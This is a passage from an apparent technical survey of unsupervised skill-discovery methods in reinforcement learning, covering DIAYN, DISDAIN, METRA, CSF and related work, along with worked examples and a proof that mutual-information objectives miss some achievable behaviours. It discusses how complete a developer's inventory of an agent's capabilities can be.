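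Changing to the forward form doesn't help. The agent visits four cells equally often, so H(S) is also ln 4, and each skill leads to one known cell, so H(S|Z) is 0. Laskin and colleagues suggest that an agent trained with the forward form might visit more cells early in training, but it can still settle on the same four.

With 100 codes, the maximum is ln 100, and the agent can reach it only by visiting every cell. The number of codes determines how much coverage the objective requires. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2023) state in *Behavior Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Skill Discovery* that, as long as the codes have less entropy than the states, the maximum is H(Z), however widely or narrowly the agent travels. A robot has far more states than any practical number of codes, so it can maximise the objective without visiting most states.

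*Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills Through Successor State Measures* (Le Tolguenec, Teichteil-Konigsbuch and colleagues, 2024) compares two sets of four skills in a maze. In the first set, each skill stays in a single cell of its own. In the second, each skill divides its time equally between two cells of its own. The second set covers eight cells instead of four, so H(S) rises from ln 4 to ln 8, but H(S|Z) also rises, from 0 to ln 2. The score is the difference between them, which stays at ln 4 even though the second set covers twice as many cells. The second set's inventory entries are vaguer, though, because each code leads to either of two cells.

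### Adding a reward for variety

Laskin and colleagues' own method, also called CIC, rewards variety directly and uses much richer codes, each a list of 64 numbers between 0 and 1. One network turns each step of a run (a state and the next state) into a point in an abstract space, and a second network does the same for each code. Training pulls each code's point towards the steps it produced and away from steps that other codes produced. The reward grows with the distance between a step's point and its nearest neighbours among earlier steps, so unusual steps earn more.

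CIC was tested on 12 tasks with a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm, with as much practice allowed as in the tests of DiMS. On a scale where 1 is expert performance, CIC's typical score was 0.77 and DIAYN's was 0.40. DIAYN's skills for the walker and the four-legged robot were frozen poses, while CIC's included walking and flipping.

CIC's skills are less suitable for a list, however, because CIC gains variety partly by giving up reliability. Its reward doesn't include a term for recognising the code. When Laskin and colleagues added one, the average score on the walker and four-legged tasks fell from 0.78 to 0.62. They describe most of the resulting skills as chaotic, although they could pick out codes that produced structured behaviour.

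The rules of a simulator can add to the list of skills that a discovery method produces. In one version of the one-legged hopper, a run ends when the robot loses its balance. In another, every run lasts 1,000 steps. DIAYN produced useful behaviour in the first version and scored almost nothing in the second. In the first version, an agent that received a reward of 1 at every step did better than DIAYN by learning to stand and balance. Some of DIAYN's hopper skills may therefore reflect the rule for ending runs, because staying upright gave the agent more steps on which to collect reward.

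Le Tolguenec and colleagues give each skill a destination instead. Their method, LEADS, estimates the *successor state measure*, which is how often a skill will visit a given state from a given starting point, with later visits discounted. In each round, it picks one of the states that a skill has visited, choosing one that the skill reaches often, that other skills rarely reach, and that earlier rounds seldom visited. Training then makes the skill more likely to go there and the others less likely, so the skills spread outwards from places they have already been.

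With six skills in the hardest of three mazes, LEADS reached 90.8 per cent coverage, compared with 43.8 for DIAYN and 54.8 for the distance-based METRA. On a robot-finger task, another distance-based method outperformed LEADS, by 93.0 per cent to 81.6. Coverage is measured relative to the best run by any method, so a method could score 100 per cent without reaching everywhere.

### Rewarding disagreement

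The usual reward is low whenever the discriminator is uncertain. This can happen because several skills visit the same state, which is a fault in the skills, or because the discriminator has too little data about that state, which more visits would fix. *Learning More Skills Through Optimistic Exploration* (Strouse, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) keeps the usual reward but adds a bonus for uncertainty caused by too little data.

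Their method, DISDAIN, distinguishes the two by training several discriminators from different random starting points. With plenty of data they come to agree, but in an unfamiliar state they tend to make different guesses. The bonus is

H(average of the guesses) − average of H(each guess).

Suppose there are two codes and two discriminators. In a new state, one discriminator gives code 1 a probability of 90 per cent and the other gives it 10 per cent. Their average is 50 per cent, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats, while each prediction on its own has an entropy of 0.325 nats. The bonus is the difference, 0.368 nats. In a familiar state that both skills visit equally often, both discriminators give code 1 a probability of 50 per cent, so the two entropies are equal and the bonus is zero. The bonus is also zero in a familiar state where both discriminators correctly identify the code.

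Strouse and colleagues calculate the number of skills learned as 2 raised to the power of the average skill reward in bits. This equals e raised to the power of the same reward in nats, so it is the same kind of count as the one for empowerment.

The first test of DISDAIN used a grid of four rooms with 104 cells. The agent started in a corner and had 20 steps, enough to reach 103 different final cells. With 128 codes available, it could get the highest score only by reaching all 103. Without a bonus, it learned fewer than 30 skills and barely left the first room. Since the objective required full coverage, the missing skills were a failure of training. With the DISDAIN bonus, the agent explored all four rooms and learned about three times as many skills, with about 90 in the best runs. A simple bonus for rarely visited cells worked about as well, but it requires counting visits to every state,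 which is impractical in large worlds. Both bonuses slowed learning and made results vary more between runs.

The second test used 57 Atari video games, with 64 codes and only the screen images as input. DISDAIN increased the number of skills in 52 games, but the gain was small in most of them. It was more than five skills in 18 games and more than ten in six. A popular exploration bonus that was not designed for skill discovery helped in only 28 games, about as many as expected by chance. These results show that the ordinary lists were incomplete, but the number of skills still missing is unknown because nobody knows how many distinguishable skills an Atari game allows.

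### When the first skill uses up the bonus

The DISDAIN bonus shrinks as the discriminators agree more. This is useful at the end of training, because the skills are then judged only on how recognisable they are. But Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) object in *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* that the first skills to reach a new room use up the bonus, so the others get none for following. They add that bonuses for unusual states push skills away from familiar areas without guiding them in any particular direction.

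Their method, DISCO-DANCE, uses one skill to lead others to the edge of the explored area:

1. Once most skills are recognisable, run each one and then take some random steps from where it ends.
2. Find the random endpoint in the emptiest area. The skill that led there becomes the guide.
3. Add new skills, which begin as copies of the guide.
4. Penalise skills that are still hard to recognise for choosing different actions from the guide.
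5. Drop the penalty once the discriminator gives a skill's code a probability above 50 per cent, so that the skill can go its own way.

The number of skills grows during training, so nobody has to choose the length of the list in advance.

Kim and colleagues measured coverage by dividing each maze into 100 squares and counting the squares that the learned skills reached. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

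| Method | Maze with narrow gaps | Ant in a U-shaped maze | Ant in a Π-shaped maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | 52.4 | 46.8 | 22.5 |
| DISDAIN | 61.7 | 45.8 | 22.9 |
| DISCO-DANCE | 86.3 | 68.3 | 39.0 |

The results support the objection, since DISDAIN's advantage over DIAYN disappears in the ant mazes. But training lasted only about five million steps, and Kim and colleagues note that DISDAIN originally needed billions of steps even in a gridworld, so it might have done better with more training. DISCO-DANCE's results also varied a good deal between runs in the maze with narrow gaps, where the standard deviation was 17 squares.

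In the Π-shaped maze, replacing DIAYN's reward with the distance-based one from Park and colleagues' 2022 paper led to coverage of 38.8 squares without a guide, almost the same as DIAYN's reward achieved with one. Using the distance-based reward and the guide together raised coverage to 45.8, so a better reward and better exploration seem to fix partly different problems.

### Coverage in work from 2025 and 2026

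Researchers still report the same failure. In a maze test in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation*, DIAYN and DADS learned distinguishable paths but had not reached the right-hand side after 250,000 steps. The paper's own method alternates between separating the skills and rewarding each skill for visiting states that are new to that skill. One skill's visit to a state should therefore not reduce the reward other skills get for reaching it, which would answer the objection to DISDAIN.

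*Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025) also derives the contrast between zero and −ln p(z), for robots that practise a task in varied ways to produce training data for other models. The robot receives the task reward rarely and late, but it receives the reward for being recognisable at every step. It may therefore stay in a few familiar states and miss others where it could do the task better.

Other recent papers treat poor coverage as an established fact. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) attributes it to the Kullback–Leibler divergence used to define mutual information. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) mentions reports of "redundant or locally confined skills" when states have many dimensions. *COLLIE* lists several remedies, including separate exploration, a bonus for varied states and removing an "anti-exploration term"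 from the objective. These are summaries of earlier findings rather than new measurements, but they suggest that mutual information alone has not solved the problem.

Better training would not necessarily lead an agent to the most informative behaviour. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) construct a five-state world in which one opening action reveals an unknown fact about how the world works. They prove that every set of skills that is optimal under DIAYN's exact objective takes this action at most half the time. The proof already assumes perfect optimisation, so improving the discriminator would not change the result.

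### What a missing entry means

If the developer's list has no entry for reaching the upper floor without a ramp, the agent may be unable to get there, or the search may have missed a way up. An agent that starts by behaving randomly will hardly ever throw a slab so that it comes to rest against the upper floor, and then walk up it. Until it does, the discriminator has no data from the upper floor, and the agent has no incentive to go there.

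A developer can learn more from the training runs than from the finished list. If the agent reached the upper floor even once during training, it can get there, although no skill does so regularly. If the agent never left the area that a random policy covers, the list provides no evidence about what it can do beyond that area. The developer could also start some runs next to a slab that already leans against the upper floor. A new entry for reaching the upper floor would then show that the agent can complete the last part of the route and that the original search missed it.

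Repeating the search with different random starts is also worthwhile, because a behaviour found in only one list shows that the others are incomplete. Agreement between the lists is much weaker evidence that they are complete, because the agent had the same incentive to stay in familiar places in every search.

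## Replacing distinguishability with distance

An agent rewarded only for being recognisable can collect the full reward without going anywhere, which is one reason the lists have gaps. A newer family of methods gives each skill code a direction and rewards the agent for travelling as far as it can in that direction. The main methods differ mostly in how they measure distance.

### Travelling in the direction of the code

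LSD, or Lipschitz-constrained skill discovery (Park et al., 2022), trains a network φ that places every state at a point on a map with as many dimensions as the code. With a two-number code, the map is flat and the code is an arrow on it.

The derivation starts from VIC. Let Δ = φ(last state) − φ(first state), the arrow that a run draws on the map. If VIC's discriminator guesses that the code is somewhere near Δ, with a bell curve of fixed width, its reward is

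−½‖z − Δ‖² = Δ·z − ½‖Δ‖² − ½‖z‖².

The last term doesn't depend on what the agent does. The first grows as the run goes further in the direction of z, but the second penalises a long Δ. If z is 1, the first two terms add up to 0.5 when Δ is 1 and to 0 when Δ is 2, so the agent loses reward by going past the point that matches its code. LSD keeps only the first term, Δ·z.

On its own, that term would let the network raise the score by enlarging the map while the agent stood almost still. LSD therefore adds a constraint:

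‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y.

Two points on the map can never be further apart than the states themselves, measured in a straight line through the numbers that describe them. (Mathematicians call a limit of this kind a Lipschitz constraint.) The only way left to draw a long arrow is to change the state a lot. The agent receives its reward step by step:

r = (φ(next state) − φ(state))·z.

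If the code points east, a step that moves the agent's point one unit east earns 1, a step north earns 0 and a step west earns −1. When these rewards are summed over a run, the intermediate points cancel and the total is Δ·z.

Suppose the two skills in the corridor end ten metres apart, the agent starts halfway between those endpoints, and the skill codes are +1 and −1. Each skill then has an LSD score of 5. If all distances shrink by a factor of 10,000, the mutual information stays at 0.693 nats, but the LSD score drops to 0.0005.

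Continuous versions of DIAYN and DADS had learned to strike poses on the four-legged ant. LSD learned to travel in many directions, without being told which numbers in the state were the ant's position. Park and colleagues write that learned skills "can effectively demonstrate the agent's capability in the environment", which is close to the idea of an inventory. But straight-line distance gives equal weight to every number in the state, so a robot arm can cover a lot of distance by waving about. When LSD received the full state of an arm and an object, it learned only to move the arm. It had moved objects in its original tests, but the researchers had restricted its input to the object's position in those tests.

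### Counting unusual changes as longer

Park and colleagues responded in 2023 with controllability-aware skill discovery, or CSD. The objective and the reward are the same as LSD's, and only the constraint changes. A second network learns from the agent's recent runs what usually happens next. For each state it predicts an average next state μ and a spread Σ, and the distance between a state s and the next state s′ is

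d(s, s′) = (s′ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s′ − μ).

This is the squared gap between what happened and what the network predicted, in units of the usual variation. A change that the current skills seldom produce therefore counts as long, and gets shorter as the agent learns to produce it. The formula is not a proper distance, since a detour can be shorter than the direct route. Park and colleagues prove that this does no harm, because the constraint has the same effect as one that uses a proper distance never larger than d.

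CSD, LSD, DIAYN and DADS were each trained on three simulated arms for 80,000 runs, with the full state as input. Only CSD learned to move the object, and it did so on all three arms. Rescaling each number in LSD's input by its typical variation did not produce the same result, so CSD's advantage seems to come from using a distance that depends on the situation and changes during training.

A simulated kitchen is closer to an inventory test, because it comes with 13 tasks that a person might list, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle. With 16 codes, CSD's skills accomplished 10 of the 13 on average, compared with four for DIAYN, two for LSD and none for DADS. Changes in the distance during training also explain the order in which the skills appeared. After about 4,000 runs, the distance was large for sliding a cabinet door. Once the arm could do that, the distance shrank, and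 the agent moved on to lifting the kettle and opening the microwave. However, a task counted as accomplished if one run in 50 succeeded, which shows that the arm can do it but not that any code does it reliably.

### Counting steps

LSD and CSD use states made of meaningful numbers, such as positions and joint angles. Straight-line distance between camera images is a poor measure of how much the scene has changed, because a change of lighting alters every pixel while a hand closing on a cup alters only a few. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) uses temporal distance instead. This is the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another, so it doesn't depend on how the states are represented.

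Their objective is the *Wasserstein dependency measure*,

I_W(S;Z) = W(p(s,z), p(s)p(z)).

Here p(s,z) is the joint distribution of states and codes, and p(s)p(z) is the distribution that results from shuffling the codes among the runs. Mutual information compares the same two distributions using only their probabilities. The Wasserstein distance W is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other, where effort is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. Skills that end far apart therefore score higher than skills that end close together, even if an observer can tell the skills apart perfectly in both cases.

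Nobody can calculate this directly for a robot, so Park and colleagues simplify it:

1. A standard theorem turns W into a search for a scoring function f(s,z). The function should be high for real pairs and low for shuffled ones, and it may not change faster than the distance does.
2. They write f as φ(s)·z, and count only the last state of the run.
3. They choose codes that average zero, which makes the shuffled part vanish.

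What remains is LSD's objective and reward with a new constraint:

‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 whenever s′ is one step from s.

Checking single steps is enough, because if the mapped point moves by at most 1 at each step, two states 30 steps apart have points at most 30 apart. Park and colleagues also show that LSD and CSD maximise the same Wasserstein measure with other distances.

### One arm and three distances

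Suppose an arm's gripper can move 5 centimetres per step and reach 60 centimetres to its left. A heavy block stands 20 centimetres to its right, and the arm can push it only half a centimetre per step. A button 5 centimetres away switches on a lamp, which appears in the state as 0 or 1. So far the arm has mostly waved about. Its gripper usually varies by 5 centimetres per step, while the readings for the block and the lamp usually vary by 0.1. CSD's network predicts that everything will stay where it is.

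| Behaviour | LSD: straight-line change | CSD: most unusual single step | METRA: steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep 60 cm through the air | 60 | 1 | 12 |
| Push the block 10 cm | 32 | 25 | 24 |
| Press the button | 5 | 101 | 1 |

Each entry is the maximum the constraint allows. LSD favours the empty sweep. CSD favours the button, then the block, at least until the arm has practised both. METRA favours the block, but only because pushing it is slow. On a slippery table where a tap sent the block 10 centimetres in two steps, the whole behaviour would take six steps and METRA would favour the sweep.

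METRA gives the agent the least incentive to press the button, even if the button controlled the lock on the door to the forbidden upper floor instead of a lamp. LSD would also give little reward for pressing it, unless somebody recorded the lock's state as 0 or 1,000 instead of 0 or 1. CSD is the only one of the three likely to single out the button press as a skill, and the arm must first press the button by accident.

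*COLLIE* mentions another option, a method called DoDont that uses a classifier's output as the distance. This puts a person's preferences into the measure.

### METRA from pixels

Park and colleagues tested METRA in five simulated environments. The agent observed its position and joint readings in the ant and half-cheetah environments, but only 64-by-64-pixel colour images in the quadruped, humanoid and kitchen arm environments. Each coverage experiment used eight training runs, and the comparison included 11 earlier methods.

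Park and colleagues measured coverage for the walking bodies by drawing 48 codes at random, running each once, and counting the one-unit squares of floor the body entered (or intervals, for the half-cheetah, which moves along a line). METRA had the best coverage in most environments. It was the only method that learned to walk in varied directions from images, for both the quadruped and the humanoid, and they believe it was the first to do so. LSD learned this from the body's readings but not from images. Methods that seek out new states did badly even on the ant, because the ant can keep finding new combinations of joint positions without going anywhere.

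A second controller that chose among METRA's skills did best or nearly best on five tasks, such as reaching a target or jumping hurdles. The map also lets an agent reach a goal without further training, by using the direction of φ(goal) − φ(current state) as the code. On five goal-reaching tasks, this beat a leading method trained specifically to reach goals. A developer could use the same method to direct the agent to a particular state, such as standing on the upper floor, and see how close it gets.

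One detail of the set-up limits what we can conclude from these results about an inventory of skills. The floor in the image-based walking tests had a colour gradient so that the agent could work out its location from the picture. On a plain floor, an image taken after a long walk might look the same as one taken at the start, and the agent would then get no reward for the walk.

The other detail is the size of the code. The ant and the humanoid had two-number codes, and in both cases the two dimensions of the map came to represent position on the floor. Park and colleagues compare this to principal component analysis, a statistical method that summarises data by the few directions of greatest variation, and prove an equivalence for a simplified version of METRA. For walking robots, the directions that take the most steps to cross are almost always across the floor. The ant's inventory then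 has a single entry, "moves in any direction", however many codes one draws. When METRA had 16 separate codes for the half-cheetah, it also found a backflip and a static posture. A larger code generally produced more variety, so whoever sets its size still influences what gets on the list.

### Is it really distance that helps?

Park and colleagues attribute METRA's success to its change of objective. The divergence in mutual information ignores distance, so an agent can maximise it with tiny differences between skills. Using the Wasserstein measure instead prevents this.

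Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, argue that the older theory can explain most of the improvement. (MISL stands for mutual information skill learning.) They first point out that METRA's constraint on its map is supposed to hold for every step, but the program enforces it with one penalty weight for all steps together, so the squared length of a step on the map only has to be at most 1 *on average*. When they trained METRA on the ant for 20 million steps, the average was 0.988, and many individual steps were well above 1. So METRA does not measure temporal distance exactly, and a rare event such as the button press might count for more than the one step in the table.

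Next they consider a well-known lower bound on the mutual information between codes and steps. Writing δ for φ(s′) − φ(s), the bound is the average of

δ·z − ln E[exp(δ·z′)],

where E averages over codes z′ drawn at random. The first term pulls a step towards the code that produced it, and the second pushes it away from other codes. Methods that learn by pulling matching pairs together and pushing mismatched ones apart are called *contrastive*. Zheng and colleagues show that METRA's averaged constraint is approximately the same as the second term. METRA's map would then be learning to maximise mutual information after all.

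The policy's reward, however, contains only δ·z. Zheng and colleagues call the missing part an anti-exploration term, and a case with only two codes, +1 and −1, shows why. The full expression for code +1 is δ − ln cosh δ, which gives 0.566 for a step of length 1 on the map, 0.675 for length 2 and 0.691 for length 3. This value can never exceed ln 2, or 0.693, the familiar ceiling for two codes. Without the second term, the rewards for the same steps are 1, 2 and 3, with no ceiling.

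They used this analysis to build a simpler method, contrastive successor features (CSF). It trains the map directly on the contrastive bound and rewards the policy with δ·z. It also predicts future movement on the map, where other methods usually predict future reward. Multiplying this prediction by any code gives the expected reward for that code.

Three experiments on the ant tested which ingredients matter:

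- Replacing METRA's map training with the contrastive bound left coverage unchanged.
- Putting the second term back into CSF's reward made it fail to discover skills.
- Changing how CSF compares steps with codes, for example by using a bell curve instead of the product δ·z, was catastrophic.

CSF matched the best earlier coverage results in four of the six environments, with ten training runs in each. It did much better than METRA in the environment with a robot arm and a bin of objects, and worse with the quadruped. On goal-reaching, it was somewhat behind METRA for the quadruped, the humanoid and the kitchen, and ahead for the ant.

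I think Zheng and colleagues' first experiment settles the narrower question, since METRA works as well without the Wasserstein machinery.

 

However, the second experiment supports Park and colleagues' criticism of mutual information. A policy trained on the full bound did not move, and CSF succeeds because its reward differs from that bound. The two groups agree on the reward that makes an agent travel and disagree mainly about which theory it belongs to.

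Raising e to DIAYN's average reward gives a rough minimum for the number of distinguishable skills in an inventory, but this doesn't work with an average of δ·z. With two codes and steps of length 3, the calculation would give about 20 skills, even though there are only two.

### What the methods handle in 2026

METRA is still the usual starting point. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* keeps METRA's temporal distance and training procedure, and adds a map that respects the symmetries of the environment. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* also builds on METRA, and identifies two faults in it that matter for listing what an agent can do.

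The first concerns old data, which METRA stores run by run, each with the code that produced it, and reuses for a long time. The policy and the map keep changing, so the same code later produces different behaviour and the stored labels go out of date. The paper's method, GenDa, relabels each old run with the direction it takes on the current map. An extra term keeps the new labels spread over all directions, because the map could otherwise shrink to a narrow region.

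The second fault is that METRA's skills depend on where the agent starts. Its training runs all begin in the same place, and its policy receives the agent's absolute position. When the researchers moved the start, the same code produced a different path. GenDa gives the policy a compressed state that omits what the map already records, mostly location.

The table gives the share of goals that a second controller reached using each method's skills, averaged over four training runs.

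| Body and input | Start | METRA | CSF | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, readings | Fixed | 52% | 35% | 83% |
| Humanoid, readings | Random | 4% | 8% | 68% |
| Quadruped, readings | Fixed | 81% | 50% | 78% |
| Quadruped, readings | Random | 4% | 1% | 35% |
| Dog, readings | Fixed | 1% | 1% | 55% |
| Fish, readings | Fixed | 0% | 0% | 79% |
| Humanoid, images | Fixed | 35% | 36% | 48% |
| Humanoid, images | Random | 16% | 18% | 30% |
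| Quadruped, images | Fixed | 60% | 40% | 64% |
| Quadruped, images | Random | 30% | 18% | 40% |

The dog is the hardest body here, with 226 numbers in its state and 38 controls. GenDa also learns quickly. Its humanoid reached 73 per cent of the goals from a fixed start after 2 million steps of practice.

The drop from 52 to 4 per cent means that an entry in a list of METRA's skills, such as "walks north", may hold only for runs that begin where training began. A developer should try each code from several starting points before writing the entry down.

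Rewards based on recognition have improved as well. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (Cui, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trains 100 skills for the Unitree A1, a real four-legged robot, with three discriminators. One receives the robot's velocities, one its tilt, and one its joint readings. The reward is the average of their scores. A frozen pose that only the joint discriminator can recognise earns about 1.5 nats out of a possible 4.6, so the robot can earn more by moving.

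In simulation, the skills covered 58.7 per cent of the range of velocities and tilts. Skills trained with a single discriminator that received all the readings covered 22.2 per cent, and most were stationary poses, although that discriminator's reward rose fastest. Skills trained with the best single discriminator, which received only velocities and tilt, covered 49.6 per cent. The skills also ran on the real robot. This approach requires a person to divide up the readings, and the coverage figure excludes the joints, so it doesn't measure how many different gaits or gestures the robot learned.

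Distance-based methods, including some that work from images, now control single walking bodies well and can operate a simulated kitchen. But the GenDa paper says that maximising temporal distance encourages large movements and hinders the small ones that precise manipulation needs. Zheng and colleagues leave open whether CSF can cope with worlds that have many objects, hidden information and more randomness. METRA and CSF learn their skills before any task, whereas Wayfarer, the agent in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), learns skills and tasks together, so the tasks influence which skills it discovers. That may suit an agent built to play games, but a list of Wayfarer's skills would favour behaviour that somebody had already rewarded.

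### Behaviours that don't travel

A list from METRA should contain fewer frozen poses than one from DIAYN, and its skills should take the agent further. That is an improvement for a developer who wants to know where a robot can go. But the list is less complete than the coverage figures suggest, because those figures count squares of floor, which is nearly what METRA maximises on a walking body, and leave out behaviours such as a handstand. Even for position, coverage can be poor, as it was in Le Tolguenec and colleagues' hardest maze.

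Repetitive behaviour is one thing a distance-based method is likely to miss. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* points out that if a robot records its posture relative to its own body, a repeated movement begins and ends in the same state. The start and end are then the same point on the map, so the total reward is zero. Adding a clock or the robot's position to the state doesn't solve this, because the map then mainly represents the added numbers. Quantities with a limited range cause a similar problem, which fits Cathomen and colleagues' finding that METRA produced much less variety in turning than DIAYN did.

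METRA also gives too little reward for changes that are hard to make but easy to undo. Distance on its map is the same in both directions, so the constraint limits it to the length of the shorter journey. Suppose the XLand agent needs 60 steps to put a slab in place and climb to the upper floor, but can drop back to where it started in three. If the constraint holds exactly, the map can place the upper floor at most three steps away. Walking to the far wall takes 40 steps each way, so the agent earns far more by going there. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetric map may be too restrictive in such environments, and suggest a distance that can differ by direction.

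A developer can fill some gaps by specifying what the skills should vary. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) learns skills that each change one part of the state with few side effects, so a lamp or a lock would get its own entries, but somebody has to list the parts first. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* (2025) reports the same limitation, as the researchers had to specify body height as something to vary to get a robot to crawl.

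Running several methods with different distances needs less foresight, because LSD, CSD and METRA would each lead the arm to pursue different changes. CSD looks the most promising for the slab trick, because it would treat even a small shift in a slab that hardly ever moves as a large distance. The agent would still have to throw the first slab by chance.

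## Whether a perfect learner would find every behaviour

Many of the gaps described so far came from training. For example, an agent stayed in familiar rooms, or an arm never touched the object in front of it. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) proves that even a perfectly trained agent would in general produce an incomplete list of skills if it maximised the mutual information between skill codes and states. Perfect training here means unlimited practice, exact probabilities and an unlimited number of skill codes.

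### Policies as points

The proof describes each policy by its state distribution, the share of time it spends in each state with later steps discounted:

ρ(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pₜ(s),

where Pₜ(s) is the probability of being in state s at step t, and γ sets how slowly later steps lose weight. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1.

Suppose the developer's building has only three states, with the agent in the west wing, in the east wing or on the forbidden upper floor. The agent can take three actions, and its chance of ending up in each place depends only on the action it takes.

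| Action | West wing | East wing | Upper floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk west | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Walk east | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Climb | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

If γ is close to 1, the starting place hardly matters, so a policy that always takes the same action has that action's row as its state distribution. One can plot each row as a point with its three numbers as coordinates.

Other policies lie between these points. An agent that tosses a fair coin before each run, and then always walks west or always walks east, has the distribution (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), halfway between the distributions of those two policies. A single policy can achieve the same distribution by choosing randomly between the two actions at every step. It walks west with probability 8/9 in the west wing, 1/9 in the east wing and 1/2 on the upper floor. The same construction works for any two policies in any environment,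 so every blend of achievable distributions is also achievable. The achievable points therefore form a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides and corners. In this building it is a triangle with the three rows as its corners.

Corners matter because, for any reward on states, at least one corner is as good as anything the agent can do. If each state s gives a reward r(s), a policy's average reward is Σ ρ(s) r(s). A blend of policies earns the average of what those policies earn, so it can never beat the best of them. Every corner is also the best point for some reward. For example, if the upper floor gives a reward of 1 and all other states give 0, climbing earns 0.2 on average and the other two actions earn 0.1.

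### An exact version of the inventory task

Eysenbach and colleagues define the *vertex discovery problem* as finding the smallest set of policies with at least one at every corner of the polytope. This is an exact version of the developer's task. The smallest set has no duplicates, and it includes a best policy for every reward defined on states, so nobody has to decide in advance which rewards matter.

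A complete list of corners would also provide the upper bound that an empowerment estimate can't. Every achievable distribution is a blend of corners, so no policy can spend more time on the upper floor than the corner policy that spends the most time there. With all three corners, the developer knows the limit is 20 per cent, but if the climbing policy is missing, it appears to be 10 per cent.

### The corners that mutual information leaves out

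One can write the mutual information as an average distance:

I(S;Z) = Σ p(z) KL(ρ(s|z) ‖ ρ(s)).

Here ρ(s|z) is the state distribution of skill z, ρ(s) is the average over all skills, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To increase the total, a learner has to put its probability on policies whose state distributions are far from the average. The learner in the proof can give any probability to any policy, and its skills are the policies with probability above zero.

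The skills that a perfect learner finds are all corners. A blend of corners is always closer to the average than the farthest corner in it, so moving probability from the blend to that corner raises the score. Every skill the learner finds is therefore the best policy for some reward.

At the optimum, the skills are all equally far from the average. If one were farther away, the learner could gain by using it more often. The skills therefore lie on something like a circle around the average, and every other corner lies on or inside it.

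*There are usually no more skills than states.* If |S| is the number of states, locating the average takes |S| − 1 numbers, because the shares must add up to 1. The radius of the circle is one more, which makes |S| unknowns. Each skill contributes one equation, so |S| skills are enough to determine them all. Another corner could lie on the same circle only by coincidence, and the proof includes a condition that rules this out.

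In the building, the policies of always walking west and always walking east each lie 0.31 nats from their average, (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). The climbing policy is only 0.04 nats away:

0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.044.

The learner therefore uses each of the first two policies half the time and never climbs. If it climbed in a tenth of its runs and split the rest equally between the other two, the mutual information would fall from 0.310 to 0.283 nats. The list thus omits climbing, the policy that doubles the agent's time on the forbidden floor, even though nothing went wrong in training.

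Adding codes doesn't help. Suppose there are three codes, all equally likely as in DIAYN. Giving each corner its own code yields 0.216 nats, while using two codes for walking west and one for walking east yields 0.279, so the learner duplicates the westward walk. With four codes, it can use two for each direction and again reach 0.310.

The shortfall can be much greater in larger worlds. A deterministic policy chooses one action in each state, so there are |A|^|S| of them, where |A| is the number of actions. With 10 states and 4 actions, there can be up to 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 corners, but the learner finds at most 10 skills. Eysenbach and colleagues give an example in which every deterministic policy is a separate corner. Often there are far fewer corners than policies. The building, for example, has 27 deterministic policies but only three corners. In a continuous world, |S| is infinite, so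 it doesn't limit the number of skills. However, a learner can miss corners even when it finds fewer skills than the limit allows. In the building, it finds only two skills, although there are three states.

These results assume that the learner has plenty of codes. With only two, it can get the maximum score by dividing the four-by-four room in half. The two skills are then blends, so a short list of skills may not consist of corners.

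Eysenbach and colleagues also tested two simple remedies:

- *Learning a best policy for each state and action separately.* In a world with three states and two actions, none of these policies was best when two of the states gave a reward. They had all learned to repeat a single move. A developer who checks how well the agent can reach each place, one at a time, may therefore miss behaviours that matter for a combination of places.
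- *Including actions in the mutual information.* This raises the limit from |S| skills to |S| × |A|, but in a worked example the learner still found only three of the six corners.

The proof applies to learners that maximise mutual information exactly. It doesn't show what METRA or CSF would find, because they train their policies on a different reward.

### A good starting point for an unknown task

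Although the list is incomplete, Eysenbach and colleagues prove that its average is the best starting point for learning an unknown task, under one model of learning. Suppose an agent begins with the distribution ρ and then receives a reward. It moves to a new distribution ρ*, and its cost is

(best possible average reward − average reward under ρ*) + KL(ρ* ‖ ρ).

The first part is the reward the agent still misses, and the KL term penalises changing its behaviour. The agent chooses the ρ* that minimises the sum of the two. According to the theorem, if an adversary picks the reward after seeing ρ, the starting point with the lowest worst-case sum is the average of the skills that maximise mutual information. That worst-case sum equals the maximum mutual information.

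The best starting point is the one whose largest distance to any policy is as small as possible. In the building, that point is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), and its largest distance is 0.310 nats. Averaging all three corners equally gives a slightly worse starting point, at 0.315 nats. The climbing policy does not affect the choice because it is already close by.

A behaviour can be missing from the list without being hard to learn, because every corner that a perfect learner omits is no farther from the average than the corners it includes. For the agent in the building, switching from the average to climbing is a change of only 0.04 nats.

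However, this model of learning, which Eysenbach and colleagues call idealised, lets the agent move directly from one state distribution to another without exploring or working out which actions produce the new one. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Task Adaptation from Skills*, add that most practical methods start a new task from one of the learned skills, not from their average. Measured from a single skill, as they propose, the climbing policy is about 0.35 nats from the nearest one listed.

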